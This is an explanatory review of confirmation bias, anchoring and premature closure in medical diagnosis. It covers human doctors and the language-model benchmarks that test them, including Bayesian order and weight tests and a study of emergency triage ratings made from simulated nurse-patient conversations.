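# Confirmation bias in language models used for diagnosis, and the methods proposed against it

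## How a diagnosis is reached, and how language models are tested on it

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read or weigh evidence in a way that favours a hypothesis one already holds. It can lead a doctor to keep a wrong diagnosis even after the findings count against it. Patients and doctors now also ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, what might explain a set of symptoms. Like a doctor, a model can settle on an early guess and keep it. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens and to test ways of preventing it.

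### An early diagnosis that outlived the evidence

Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, analysed the case of a previously healthy 44-year-old man who came to hospital after two days of headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain that suggested cancer or infection. A biopsy found signs of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, and the team provisionally diagnosed vasculitis of the brain. The man took steroids and a drug that suppresses the immune system, felt better and went home. Over the following months, repeat scans showed the lesions growing, but the diagnosis did not change. Four months after his first visit, he came back disoriented and struggling with language. A second biopsy showed glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer.

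Newman-Toker does not fault the first diagnosis, since vasculitis accounted for all the recent symptoms and starting treatment was reasonable. The trouble began when the doctors took the man's improvement as confirmation. Steroids also relieve the symptoms of brain tumours with swelling around them, so the improvement was weak evidence for either disease. The pathologist's doubts did not fully reach the treating team. During follow-up, the provisional diagnosis became a certain one, both in the chart and in the doctors' minds, and nobody reconsidered it when the scans got worse.

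### Hypotheses first, findings second

Doctors normally have a diagnosis in mind early. In the 1970s the psychologist Arthur Elstein and others watched physicians and students think aloud while examining standardised patients (people trained to present a case). *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* recounts that they formed one or a few hypotheses near the start and then gathered information to confirm or refute them. Psychologists call this the hypothetico-deductive method. *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002) explains that each hypothesis predicts other findings, which the doctor then looks for. The working list of candidates, ordered by likelihood, is the differential diagnosis, and it is usually short. *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* (Hausmann, Zulian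 and colleagues, 2016) followed 11 junior doctors through 55 real emergency cases and counted an average of 3.2 suspected diagnoses per case.

Students used the same method as experts, but experts had better hypotheses. In easy cases, experts often recognise the pattern without explicitly testing hypotheses. Hard cases need the slower process of explicit testing, where the early list of hypotheses hinders as well as helps. Elstein and Schwarz point out that in many complex problems the initial list does not include the right answer, and that a clinician "may quickly become psychologically committed" to one hypothesis, which makes it harder to rethink the case.

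The standard for how far a finding ought to move a diagnosis is Bayes's theorem. In its simplest form it compares two diagnoses:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding under one diagnosis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the biopsy the doctors put the odds of vasculitis against tumour at 4 to 1. If improvement on steroids is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If growing lesions are ten times as probable with a tumour as with vasculitis, the ratio is 1/10 and the odds fall to 4 to 10, so the tumour now leads with a probability of about 71%. By the same arithmetic, the questions worth asking are those whose answers could change the odds a lot, as *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* also argues.

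Bayes's theorem also implies that the order of the findings should make no difference, which experimenters can test. Order does affect human doctors' judgments, but not always in the same direction. Elstein and Schwarz report that people revise too little from their starting point, but also that they give more weight to information presented late in a case than to information presented early. They add that clinicians forget facts that do not fit a favoured hypothesis and discount negative findings, which in Bayesian terms means using the wrong likelihood ratios.

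### Research on diagnostic error

Studies of real mistakes made early commitment to a diagnosis a central concern of the field. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors and found cognitive factors in 74% of them. The most common single cause was premature closure, in which the doctor stopped considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. Faulty knowledge was uncommon.

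Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician at Dalhousie University in Canada, had by then begun to catalogue the biases behind such errors, and studies of language models still use his categories. For *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, Croskerry and Campbell (2021) reviewed 30 misdiagnoses from two emergency departments with the physicians involved and recorded the order in which the biases appeared. Anchoring, which means giving the first information too much weight, was the most frequent, in 16 cases, and its average position in the sequence was 1.69. Premature closure and confirmation bias each appeared in 10 cases, at average positions of 3.89 and 5.10. Clear gaps in knowledge appeared in only five. If that order is right, anchoring comes first and the other errors tend to follow from it, so it would be the natural place to intervene. According to *Clarifying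 the muddle*, the official report *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* also named anchoring and premature closure as major contributors to misdiagnosis.

The evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers. Reviewers who know that a diagnosis was wrong can easily see bias in the steps that led to it, and Croskerry and Campbell call every bias they identified only "probable". *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* sets out the opposing view, that such reviews underestimate the role of missing knowledge. An experiment by Al Essa and colleagues, *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, partly supports both views. They placed a misleading feature early in a case, late in it, or nowhere. Students cut their work on the case short only when the feature came early, which is direct evidence of premature closure. But Norman (2026)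 reports in a commentary, *The stories the data can tell*, that students who saw no misleading feature were right only 27% of the time. Much of the error in that experiment can therefore be explained without bias.

Part of this dispute is easier to settle with language models than with doctors, because a doctor would remember a case from the first time. An experimenter can give one model the same case a hundred times, change only the order of two sentences, and compare the answers.

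### How a language model works through a case

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes the probability of each possible next token from all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The prompt is the text a person supplies. The context is everything the model works from at a given moment: the operator's instructions, the prompt, the case notes, any earlier exchanges and whatever the model has already written. The only other information it has is what training left in its internal settings.

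A model's own early guess therefore becomes part of its input. Once it has written that a patient probably has pneumonia, those words influence everything it writes next, as the blood results do, but it can still change its diagnosis. *MamaReason* (2026) had a model continue from saved first passes of reasoning. In one case, the first pass decided to "stick with vasa previa", a complication of pregnancy, and the continuation correctly gave the same answer. In another, the first pass chose juvenile arthritis, and the continuation correctly switched to osteosarcoma, a bone cancer.

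Many current models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps give them room to compare alternatives, and also more of their own text to build on. A model becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop and lets it act, for instance by ordering a medical test, reading the result and choosing the next step, and its context then grows long. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) present OncoRounds, a test of models acting as agents in blood cancer cases, where the record of a single case can exceed 10,000 tokens. They note that models retrieve material from the middle of a long context less reliably, so a late but decisive result can have little effect even when it is in the context.

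### Three test formats

Researchers test models on diagnosis in three main ways, which differ in who controls the flow of findings.

| Format | How findings arrive | Failures it can show | Failures it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete vignette | All at once, in writing | Misweighing findings; accepting a suggested diagnosis; answering when the evidence supports no answer | One-sided questions; ending the search too soon |
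| Case revealed in stages | In an order the experimenter sets | Anchoring on the first findings; failing to revise | One-sided questions; ending the search too soon |
| Interactive case | Only when the model asks | One-sided questions; ending the search too soon | Without further controls, whether bad questions or bad interpretation caused an error |

Vignettes are easy to write and alter, which makes them good for controlled comparisons. Many come from *MedQA*, a widely used set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold 1,000 *MedQA* cases in three voices while keeping the clinical facts the same. For one patient, 8 of 11 models chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia, when the account was in a clinical voice, and 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia when it was in a cultural one. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature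 Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 500 *MedQA* questions, and five leading models still picked one of the remaining answers 55–81% of the time. The models had no grounds for those answers, though some of the rate probably reflects the format, since exam questions are normally answered by choosing an option.

In a vignette, someone has already decided which findings matter and written them down, whereas a practising doctor also has to decide what information to collect, as *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* stresses. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* argues that confirmation bias is more likely when information comes in sequence, and that case notes with everything upfront are a poor way to study it. Research on human doctors has the same weakness. Croskerry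 and Campbell cite a review in which 77% of 213 studies of bias in medicine relied on hypothetical vignettes.

Staged cases give the model information in steps, as a clinician would receive it. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) had models judge how urgently a patient needed care at five points in a conversation with a nurse. Evidence that arrived after the chief complaint, the reason the patient gives for coming, did not improve the judgements. A staged test can show whether a model clings to its earlier answers only if those answers stay in the context. If each stage is a fresh prompt, the test can show only how the model handles more or less information.

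In an interactive case, the model starts with little information and must ask for the rest. *MTDiag* (2026) gives the example of a patient with giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of arteries in the head. The model immediately assumes migraine, asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and diagnoses tension-type headache. None of its questions tests for arteritis, whose telling symptoms would have been included in a vignette. A scorer can see this omission because *MTDiag* links each question to the disease whose symptoms it probes.

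OncoRounds gives a fuller example, with cases that run over three rounds, from outpatient visit to molecular results, and a model that may request one item per turn. One patient had a fever, low oxygen and low blood counts after a stem-cell transplant. The model Qwen3 Next 80B diagnosed infection, kept that diagnosis through all three rounds, and never identified the relapse of the patient's bone marrow disease. The evaluator, a language model whose published excerpts the researchers reviewed, labelled this anchoring. However, the patient did have a fungal pneumonia, so the first diagnosis was correct but incomplete. The case is at least as good an example of search satisficing, which means ending the search after finding one plausible explanation.

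Interactive tests also introduce artefacts. In OncoRounds, about a third of requests were invalid or asked for something not yet available, and these failed requests alone could discourage a model from making more. In another OncoRounds case, Qwen's written reasoning cites a "partially correct" mark on its previous answer as a reason to keep the diagnosis. A model that keeps its answer after such feedback may be making a sensible inference.

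Telling whether a model asked poor questions or misinterpreted the answers requires an additional test. *ELICITED* (2026) has models question a simulated patient and passes the results to the same reader for every model, then separately has the models interpret a finished dialogue. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) took cases in which a model had submitted a wrong diagnosis too early and supplied the evidence it had not waited for. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis then ranked first in 49.2–78.4% of these cases, which shows that the model could interpret the evidence well enough but had stopped before seeing it. In the remaining cases, stopping later would not have been enough.

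### How good the models are in 2026

Leading models now match or beat physicians on many diagnostic tests. The most thorough comparison is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). OpenAI's o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its differential for 78.3% of 143 difficult teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers also asked o1 and two experienced physicians for up to five diagnoses at three points in each of 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers reported the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

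| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was widest at triage, where the least information was available. The study first appeared in 2024 as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, and newer models have long since replaced o1. The emergency cases came from the written record, so hospital staff had already chosen what to ask and which tests to run. Of the three formats, this was a staged test, so it could not show how o1 would have searched for information itself.

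In other work from 2026, Arya Rao and colleagues, whose study HealthDay (2026) summarised, found that models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at generating a differential. In OncoRounds, also from 2026, all 32 models scored lowest on the differential, averaging 43.6% against 66.6% for the main diagnosis. Braitsch and colleagues concede that this is the most subjective part of their scoring, and they tested no physicians for comparison. Both findings are compatible with Brodeur's, because a list of five can contain the right answer even if the other four are poor alternatives. For models this strong, how they fail when the first guess is wrong is now a bigger worry than a low average score, and a model with a thin list of alternatives then has few other diagnoses to consider.

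## Anchoring, confirmation bias and premature closure told apart

A doctor or model is often right to keep a first diagnosis after a contrary finding. If the diagnosis was initially much more likely than the alternatives, one such finding should not overturn it, and dropping it at once would give the finding too much weight. Before calling a kept diagnosis biased, a researcher needs to know how much the evidence should have lowered its probability.

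### When keeping a diagnosis is right

Bayes's theorem sets that standard. When there are several findings, each one in turn multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a doctor suspects that a breathless patient has heart failure. The main alternative is miliary tuberculosis, an infection that has spread through the blood to many organs. The starting odds are 4 to 1 in favor of heart failure. The doctor then learns that the patient has had night sweats for weeks and lives with a relative who has tuberculosis. Each finding is three times as likely in a patient with miliary tuberculosis as in one with heart failure. The findings are also independent, meaning that among patients with the same disease, those with one finding are no more likely to have the other.

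After the first finding, the odds of heart failure against tuberculosis are 4 to 3, so the doctor is right to keep heart failure as the leading diagnosis. After the second, the odds are 4 to 9, so tuberculosis leads with a probability of about 69%, and the doctor should switch.

Suppose someone counts contrary evidence at half its weight. The weight of a finding is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, because logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum and each finding contributes a fixed amount to it. Halving the logarithm of 3 gives the logarithm of √3, so each contrary finding now divides the odds by √3, or about 1.73, instead of 3.

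| Stage | Probability of heart failure, full weight | Probability of heart failure, contrary evidence at half weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before either finding | 80% | 80% |
| After the night sweats | 57% | 70% |
| After the exposure at home | 31% | 57% |

The half-weight reasoner still ranks the wrong disease first, even though it ignored nothing. Its confidence fell at each step, and a record of its thinking would mention both findings.

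### Several faults, one wrong answer

A final figure of 57% does not reveal what went wrong, because quite different faults lead to it.

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked them whether African countries' share of United Nations membership was above or below the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the share. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. The number was irrelevant to the question, so the whole difference was error.

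In medicine, the first information, such as the chief complaint, is usually real evidence and deserves some weight. Anchoring means giving it too much. *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond*, adapted from a 2003 paper by Croskerry, describes clinical anchoring as locking on to salient features of the first presentation and failing to adjust later. In the example, a reasoner who gave the breathlessness three times its proper force would start at odds of 12 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Even if the reasoner then weighed both later findings correctly, the odds would finish at 12 to 9, a 57% probability of heart failure.

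The standard review, *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), defines the bias as "seeking or interpreting of evidence in ways that are partial to existing beliefs". *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) found that people trying to discover a rule mostly tested examples that fitted their guess, which is the seeking form. Nickerson connects the interpreting form to the likelihood ratio. People tend to consider how well a finding fits the favoured hypothesis but not how well it fits the rival. Breathlessness fits heart failure very well, but if it is just as common in miliary tuberculosis, it doesn't help distinguish the two. The half-weight reasoner in the table has the interpreting form of the bias.

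Premature closure is an error of timing, which the catalogue defines as accepting a diagnosis before fully verifying it. A reasoner who stops after hearing about the night sweats has odds of 4 to 3 for heart failure, which is again 57%. That figure is correct given what the reasoner knows, and the mistake is not asking about the household.

Search satisficing also ends an inquiry early, but the diagnosis already found may be correct. The catalogue's examples are second fractures and second poisons, which doctors miss after finding the first. *An Iterative and Collaborative End-to-End Methodology Applied to Digital Mental Health* classes search satisficing as a subtype of premature closure. A test that gives a model full marks for one correct diagnosis cannot detect it. The odds between two competing diagnoses cannot represent it either, because the patient may have both diseases.

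Deference to a suggested diagnosis is a separate category because the hypothesis comes from someone else. Merck Manuals' *Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making* classes one version of it, in which a consultant accepts an earlier working diagnosis without reviewing the data, as premature closure. Deferring is sometimes correct, because a suggestion is evidence. Its likelihood ratio depends on how often the source names heart failure in patients who have it, compared with patients who have tuberculosis. A careful specialist's suggestion might deserve a ratio of 3, and a stranger's guess a ratio close to 1. But if the specialist reasoned from the same two findings, the suggestion adds little, and applying the full ratio counts those findings twice. A reasoner who assigns a ratio of 3 to a worthless suggestion of heart failure ends at odds of 12 to 9 for heart failure, or 57%.

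Someone who does not know how strongly night sweats and household exposure point to tuberculosis, and who takes each likelihood ratio to be 1.73, will get exactly the same result as the half-weight column without favouring any hypothesis.

To tell these faults apart, an experimenter has to vary the case and watch what changes.

| Fault | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | An irrelevant early detail shifts the answer, or early findings count for more than the same findings later, whichever diagnosis they favour |
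| Confirmation bias | Later findings lose weight only when they oppose the leading diagnosis, or the questions asked could not have counted against it |
| Premature closure | The reasoner commits while decisive findings are still available, and changes to the right answer on receiving them |
| Search satisficing | The reasoner misses the second of two diseases, though it finds that disease when the patient has nothing else |
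| Deference | The answer moves towards whichever disease someone names, by more than the source's reliability justifies |
| Missing knowledge | The reasoner misjudges the finding even on its own, with no diagnosis yet in play |

The biases in the table are harder to separate in real cases because one error can lead to another, as the order of errors in Croskerry and Campbell's cases suggested. The terms also overlap. Nickerson counts the extra influence of early information as a form of confirmation bias, which therefore includes much of what others call anchoring. Croskerry acknowledges "considerable overlap" among the entries in his catalogue. Norman points out that when researchers tested whether reviewers agree on which biases a case contains, the reviewers did not. A study that has people or models read a transcript and label the bias therefore provides weaker evidence than one that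 changes the case.

### Two tests that follow from the rule

Multiplication gives the same product in any order. If a reasoner receives the household exposure first and the night sweats second, it should still end at 9 to 4 for tuberculosis. This remains true when the findings are not independent. The probability of finding A and finding B together, under a given disease, can be worked out from either end:

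P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

Each finding's contribution may depend on the findings before it, but the total contribution does not depend on their order. An experimenter can therefore shuffle the findings of a case and expect the same final diagnosis, without knowing any likelihood ratios. The shuffle should change only the order of presentation, and each finding should keep its date, because a fever before antibiotics is a different fact from a fever after them.

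People fail this test in at least some settings. Nickerson recounts an experiment by Peterson and DuCharme in which people saw coloured chips drawn one at a time and estimated which of two urns they came from. The first 30 draws favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other, so the evidence was even after 60. The participants still leaned towards the urn that the early draws had favoured.

The evidence from medical students is less clear. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* reports an experiment that placed a misleading feature at the start or end of a case. Accuracy was 27% without the feature, 11% with it at the start and 17% with it at the end, and the difference between start and end was not statistically significant. Norman argues that the fall from 27% does not prove bias, because a Bayesian program would also raise the probability of a disease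 when a new finding supports it. On this argument, only a difference between early and late placement would be proof of bias, and the difference in this experiment was small.

Students did read faster with the early feature, at 0.44 seconds per word compared with 0.49 without any such feature. The researchers take this as a direct measure of premature closure, but accept that students reading only to verify a first idea might also have read faster. They had also instructed the students to work quickly and told them that first impressions are often correct, which could have encouraged them to stop early.

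Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the order test on language models on a large scale in *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*. Their 1,050 cases come from published reports and contain about 26 findings each. A model receives one finding per turn and either waits or submits one of ten candidate diagnoses, which ends the case. The researchers shuffled only the findings that came before the point where the evidence first rules out every candidate but one. Across nine models, shuffling changed 29.0–52.9% of outcomes.

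Much of that could arise because the model stops before seeing all the findings. A model that submits its answer on the fourth finding has seen different evidence under each order, so giving different answers does not violate Bayes's theorem. The stricter comparison uses only pairs of runs in which the model was still waiting at the marked point under both orders, and so had the same evidence. In these pairs, order had little effect on the probabilities the model gave to the ten candidate diagnoses, but it did affect what the model finally did, and a substantial share of the outcomes differed.

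Chance is another reason for caution. Models often choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield two different answers. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, handles this with a subtraction:

order effect = share of answers that change when the order changes − share that change when the order stays the same

Feng and colleagues define their disagreement rates without this subtraction, so some of the disagreement they found may be ordinary variation between runs.

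The other test is whether contrary findings count at full weight. It is harder to run, because it requires knowing which diagnosis the reasoner favours and how strong each finding is. Underweighting contrary evidence also doesn't prove confirmation bias, since some reasoners underweight all new evidence, which psychologists call conservatism. A matched pair of findings can distinguish confirmation bias from conservatism. If the odds again start at 4 to 1 for heart failure, one finding that favours it 3 to 1 and one that opposes it 3 to 1 should cancel, leaving heart failure at 80%. They also cancel for a reasoner who halves the weight of both. A reasoner who halves the weight of only the contrary finding becomes more confident after balanced evidence, ending at about 87%.

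Each test can miss a bias that the other detects. A reasoner that always favours heart failure, and halves the weight of any evidence against it, reaches the same wrong answer however the findings are shuffled, so it passes the order test. The order test does detect a reasoner that favours whichever disease is currently ahead. Suppose two diseases start equally likely, and one 3-to-1 finding supports each. Correct weighing leaves them equally likely, but a reasoner that halves the weight of evidence against the current leader gives 63% to whichever disease had its finding first.

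Few likelihood ratios have been published, which limits the weight test in practice. With a model, an experimenter can instead ask in separate conversations how probable each finding is under each disease, then check whether the model's diagnosis of the full case agrees with those probabilities. A mismatch would be hard to attribute to missing knowledge, though the model's diagnosis may not be based on the probabilities it gives when asked.

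### Recording the hypothesis before the cue

Many experiments on suggested diagnoses use neither test. Researchers add a suggestion to a vignette, find that it changes the diagnosis, and attribute the change to a particular bias. Martínez and Martínez (2026) object to that attribution in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*. Their example is an experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues, titled as a study of anchoring, in which a diagnosis suggested by the patient influenced physicians' decisions. Martínez and Martínez accept that the suggestion had this effect but dispute that anchoring explains it.

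One argument is that a true anchor need not carry any information, as when a random number from a wheel of fortune shifts people's estimates. A patient who says "I think it's cancer" has given the doctor a hypothesis. The doctor may give those words too much weight, which would be anchoring. The doctor may instead start looking for signs of cancer and explaining away signs against it, which would be confirmation bias. The final diagnosis looks the same either way. The experiment cannot show which bias was at work because it did not record what the physicians suspected before the suggestion.

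To tell these biases apart, Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment that varies the type of cue and its timing. The cue is either neutral, such as "you are the 47th patient today", or relevant to a diagnosis, such as the patient's suggestion. Participants write down their hypotheses either before or after they receive it. This produces four groups, and a fifth with no cue serves as a control. Differences between the two neutral groups would isolate anchoring. Differences between the two groups given a relevant cue would show whether a meaningful cue works differently on someone who already has a hypothesis. Martínez and Martínez also want researchers to track the diagnostic process, for instance by logging which tests a doctor orders. Repeated requests for tests that could only support the suggested disease would point to confirmation bias.

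The strongest part of the proposal is the call to record hypotheses first, which has a precedent. According to Nickerson, Wetherick objected to Wason's experiment in 1962 on the grounds that nobody can tell whether a person is trying to confirm or eliminate a hypothesis without knowing which hypothesis the person has in mind. The neutral cue is less convincing. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the wheel's number and the estimate were both percentages, so the number could influence the estimate. "The 47th patient" does not suggest any disease, so even if it failed to change a diagnosis, doctors might still overweight a first symptom. Martínez and Martínez also present the design only as a proposal and report no data from it.

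Writing a hypothesis down could commit a person to it. The problem is worse for a language model, because its written answer becomes part of its input, but experimenters can avoid this by using a copy of the conversation. Feng and colleagues made a copy at each turn, read the probabilities of the candidate diagnoses from it, and let the original continue unchanged. An experimenter could do the same just before and just after a suggestion, and the difference between the two readings would measure deference. To measure confirmation bias, the experimenter could compare the weight the model gives to later findings with the weight it gives them in a run where nobody made a suggestion.

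### What the terms can mean for a language model

All these definitions mention beliefs, or at least a hypothesis that somebody holds. A doctor can report a belief or hypothesis, but researchers studying a model have only what it writes and the probabilities it assigns to possible words. They disagree about whether terms from human psychology apply to models.

One answer is to define each bias purely by behaviour, as researchers have done for people. *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* used software that logged each finding and hypothesis as pathologists entered it. The software recorded an anchoring bias when a pathologist entered a hypothesis early and did not adjust it after reporting findings that failed to support it. Nickerson's definition doesn't require a motive, since he includes bias in people who have no stake in the answer.

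He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, take the behavioural approach furthest. They start from another consequence of Bayes's theorem: nobody should be able to predict the direction of a belief change from the current belief alone. A doctor who knows that further thought will raise an 80% confidence in heart failure ought to be above 80% already. The researchers had models reason about many questions, scored the belief expressed at successive steps from 0 to 1, and fitted a line:

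change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

The slope M is zero for an ideal reasoner. A positive slope means that beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. M was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned step by step. Its average ranged from 0.037 for forecasting questions to 0.103 for contested opinions. At a slope of 0.1, a 50-point gap between two beliefs widens by 5 points at each step.

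That measurement is precise, but He and colleagues distinguish it from confirmation bias because it describes a pattern over many questions and cannot show that any single answer is biased. Excessive caution at the start would also produce a positive slope, because a model that first writes 60% where 80% is right, and then corrects itself, moves predictably in the direction it already leaned. However, the forecasting set-ups with scores further from zero also tended to make less accurate predictions, which counts against that explanation. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 4, none of the questions was medical, and the study examined the models' own reasoning, not their response to new outside evidence.

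One argument against using the human terms for language models is that they imply human causes. Norman summarises Kahneman's view that human biases come from mental shortcuts, which people need because their working memory is limited. A language model may give a similar wrong answer for an unrelated reason. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), which studies anchoring as a shift in the probabilities of a model's possible outputs, warns against treating similar behaviour as evidence of equivalent processes. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) argues that people also make the reverse error, wrongly concluding from a model's human-like language that human thought works like the model. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* used a controlled experiment, comparing vignettes that differed in one demographic detail. Such a comparison can establish that the detail changed the diagnosis,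 but not why the model responded to it.

Researchers also measure what a model "believes" in different ways. He and colleagues had a second model rate the confidence expressed in the text, because they considered word probabilities and stated confidence both poorly calibrated. Feng and colleagues used the word probabilities. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In the order test, where models were given the same evidence in two orders, the probabilities barely moved but some of the final answers changed, so the models appeared nearly free of order effects only when judged by their probabilities.

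The behavioural definition is good enough for measuring errors, because misdiagnosing tuberculosis as heart failure is just as bad for the patient whether or not the cause has a counterpart in human psychology. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. For doctors, Martínez and Martínez suggest delays and alternative starting points against anchoring, and a deliberate search for contrary evidence against confirmation bias. Each remedy targets a mechanism in the human mind, and a model's errors may have different causes even if they share the same names. Each remedy therefore needs its own trial on models, with a measure that can show which error it reduced.

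## Anchoring on the first findings

Triage nurses usually learn the chief complaint first. A model that anchors on it will adjust its judgement too little in response to later findings. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* claims most directly that current models do this. Dipankar Srirag and colleagues had six models rate the urgency of emergency patients as a nurse and patient talked, and the ratings stopped improving after the first four turns. But anchoring may not be the reason, and the paper's own reordering tests count against it.

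### Urgency judged from a growing conversation

The ratings follow the Emergency Severity Index, which most American emergency departments use. Level 1 patients need immediate life-saving treatment, and level 5 patients need no tests, scans or other hospital resources. Srirag and colleagues took 425 real emergency records, spread almost evenly over the five levels, and had language models turn each record into a conversation of about 20 turns. Two emergency clinicians wrote a second, smaller set by hand. This set has 50 conversations according to the paper's text, though some of the figure captions give 40.

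Each model rated every conversation at five points, first after the opening four turns, which contain the chief complaint, and then after each quarter of the rest. Every rating came from a fresh prompt, so the model never saw its earlier answers. For comparison, the models also rated the complete written records.

The score is quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the correct level:

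kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two levels, so rating a level 1 patient as level 5 counts 16 times as much as rating the same patient as level 2. A model that rates every patient as level 3 scores 0.

| Model | Complete record | Opening four turns | Whole conversation |
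|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 |

All six models did worse on the simulated conversations than on the records. The two Qwen models got measurably worse as the conversation went on, while the changes in the other four could have been due to chance. The models scored higher on the clinician-written conversations, with final scores between 0.48 and 0.63. Those scores had not changed measurably since the opening, but the set is too small to rule out a gain of 0.15.

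One explanation other than bias is that the later turns contained little useful information. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) had models diagnose 1,053 cases from different amounts of information, and adding triage vital signs and past history to the chief complaint and the patient's sex raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. But judging urgency is a different task from diagnosis, and the triage rules include vital signs. Three clinicians also rated 50 of the simulated conversations, choosing at each point whether to commit or wait. They tended to wait for the later turns and scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943, while the best model scored 0.295 under the same rules. (The abstract gives the highest clinician score as 0.929, but the paper's table gives 0.943.)

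The clinicians' success shows that the conversations contained enough information for the task. It is less reliable evidence of how people would perform in a real emergency department, because models wrote the conversations from cases with a known level and may have included clearer clues than real patients give. The clinicians had between three months and two years of emergency experience. Most models committed to an answer earlier than the clinicians did, but that explains little of the performance gap, since the models did no better when they had to read the whole conversation.

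Srirag and colleagues ran the main tests with reasoning mode off, then tried three common remedies: turning reasoning mode on, telling the model to list vital signs and warning symptoms before applying the triage rules (plan-and-solve prompting), and taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model. None of them raised the level at which scores plateaued. Claude's score on whole conversations fell from 0.346 to 0.289 with reasoning mode, 0.263 with plan-and-solve and 0.287 with voting. Voting can only cancel errors that differ between answers, and even different models shared many of these errors. On whole conversations, pairs of models agreed at an average kappa of 0.73, far above any model's agreement with the correct triage level.

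### Moving the chief complaint to the end

The researchers altered the simulated conversations to find out what the ratings depended on. They deleted the first four turns, moved them to the end, or shuffled the whole conversation in pairs of turns. The table shows the change in each model's score on the whole conversation.

| Model | Opening deleted | Opening moved to the end | Everything shuffled |
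|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.019 | −0.018 | −0.025 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.022 | −0.003 | −0.009 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.010 | +0.013 | −0.001 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | −0.089 | −0.034 | −0.016 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | −0.040 | −0.020 | −0.016 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | −0.062 | −0.026 | +0.018 |

Gemma 4 E4B and the two Qwen models did worse when the opening was missing, and these three changes are the only ones that are clearly more than chance. Deleting stretches of the later conversation made almost no difference to the final score.

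Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint. In the strict sense, though, anchoring means giving information more weight because it comes first. The models scored about the same when the chief complaint came last and when the turns came in random order, as would be expected if order had no effect. The content of the chief complaint also mattered less than the paper's title suggests, because Claude, GPT-5.5 and the larger Gemma model still performed adequately without it. They could probably infer most of it from the later turns, since the versions that models wrote from those turns alone were fairly close in meaning to the recorded one.

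A steady average could hide changes in individual ratings that cancel out, and the paper does not count those changes. On the clinician-written conversations, GPT-5.5 did lose 0.09 from the shuffle. Still, the results mostly suggest that position is not the cause, and they do not explain why the later evidence did not help.

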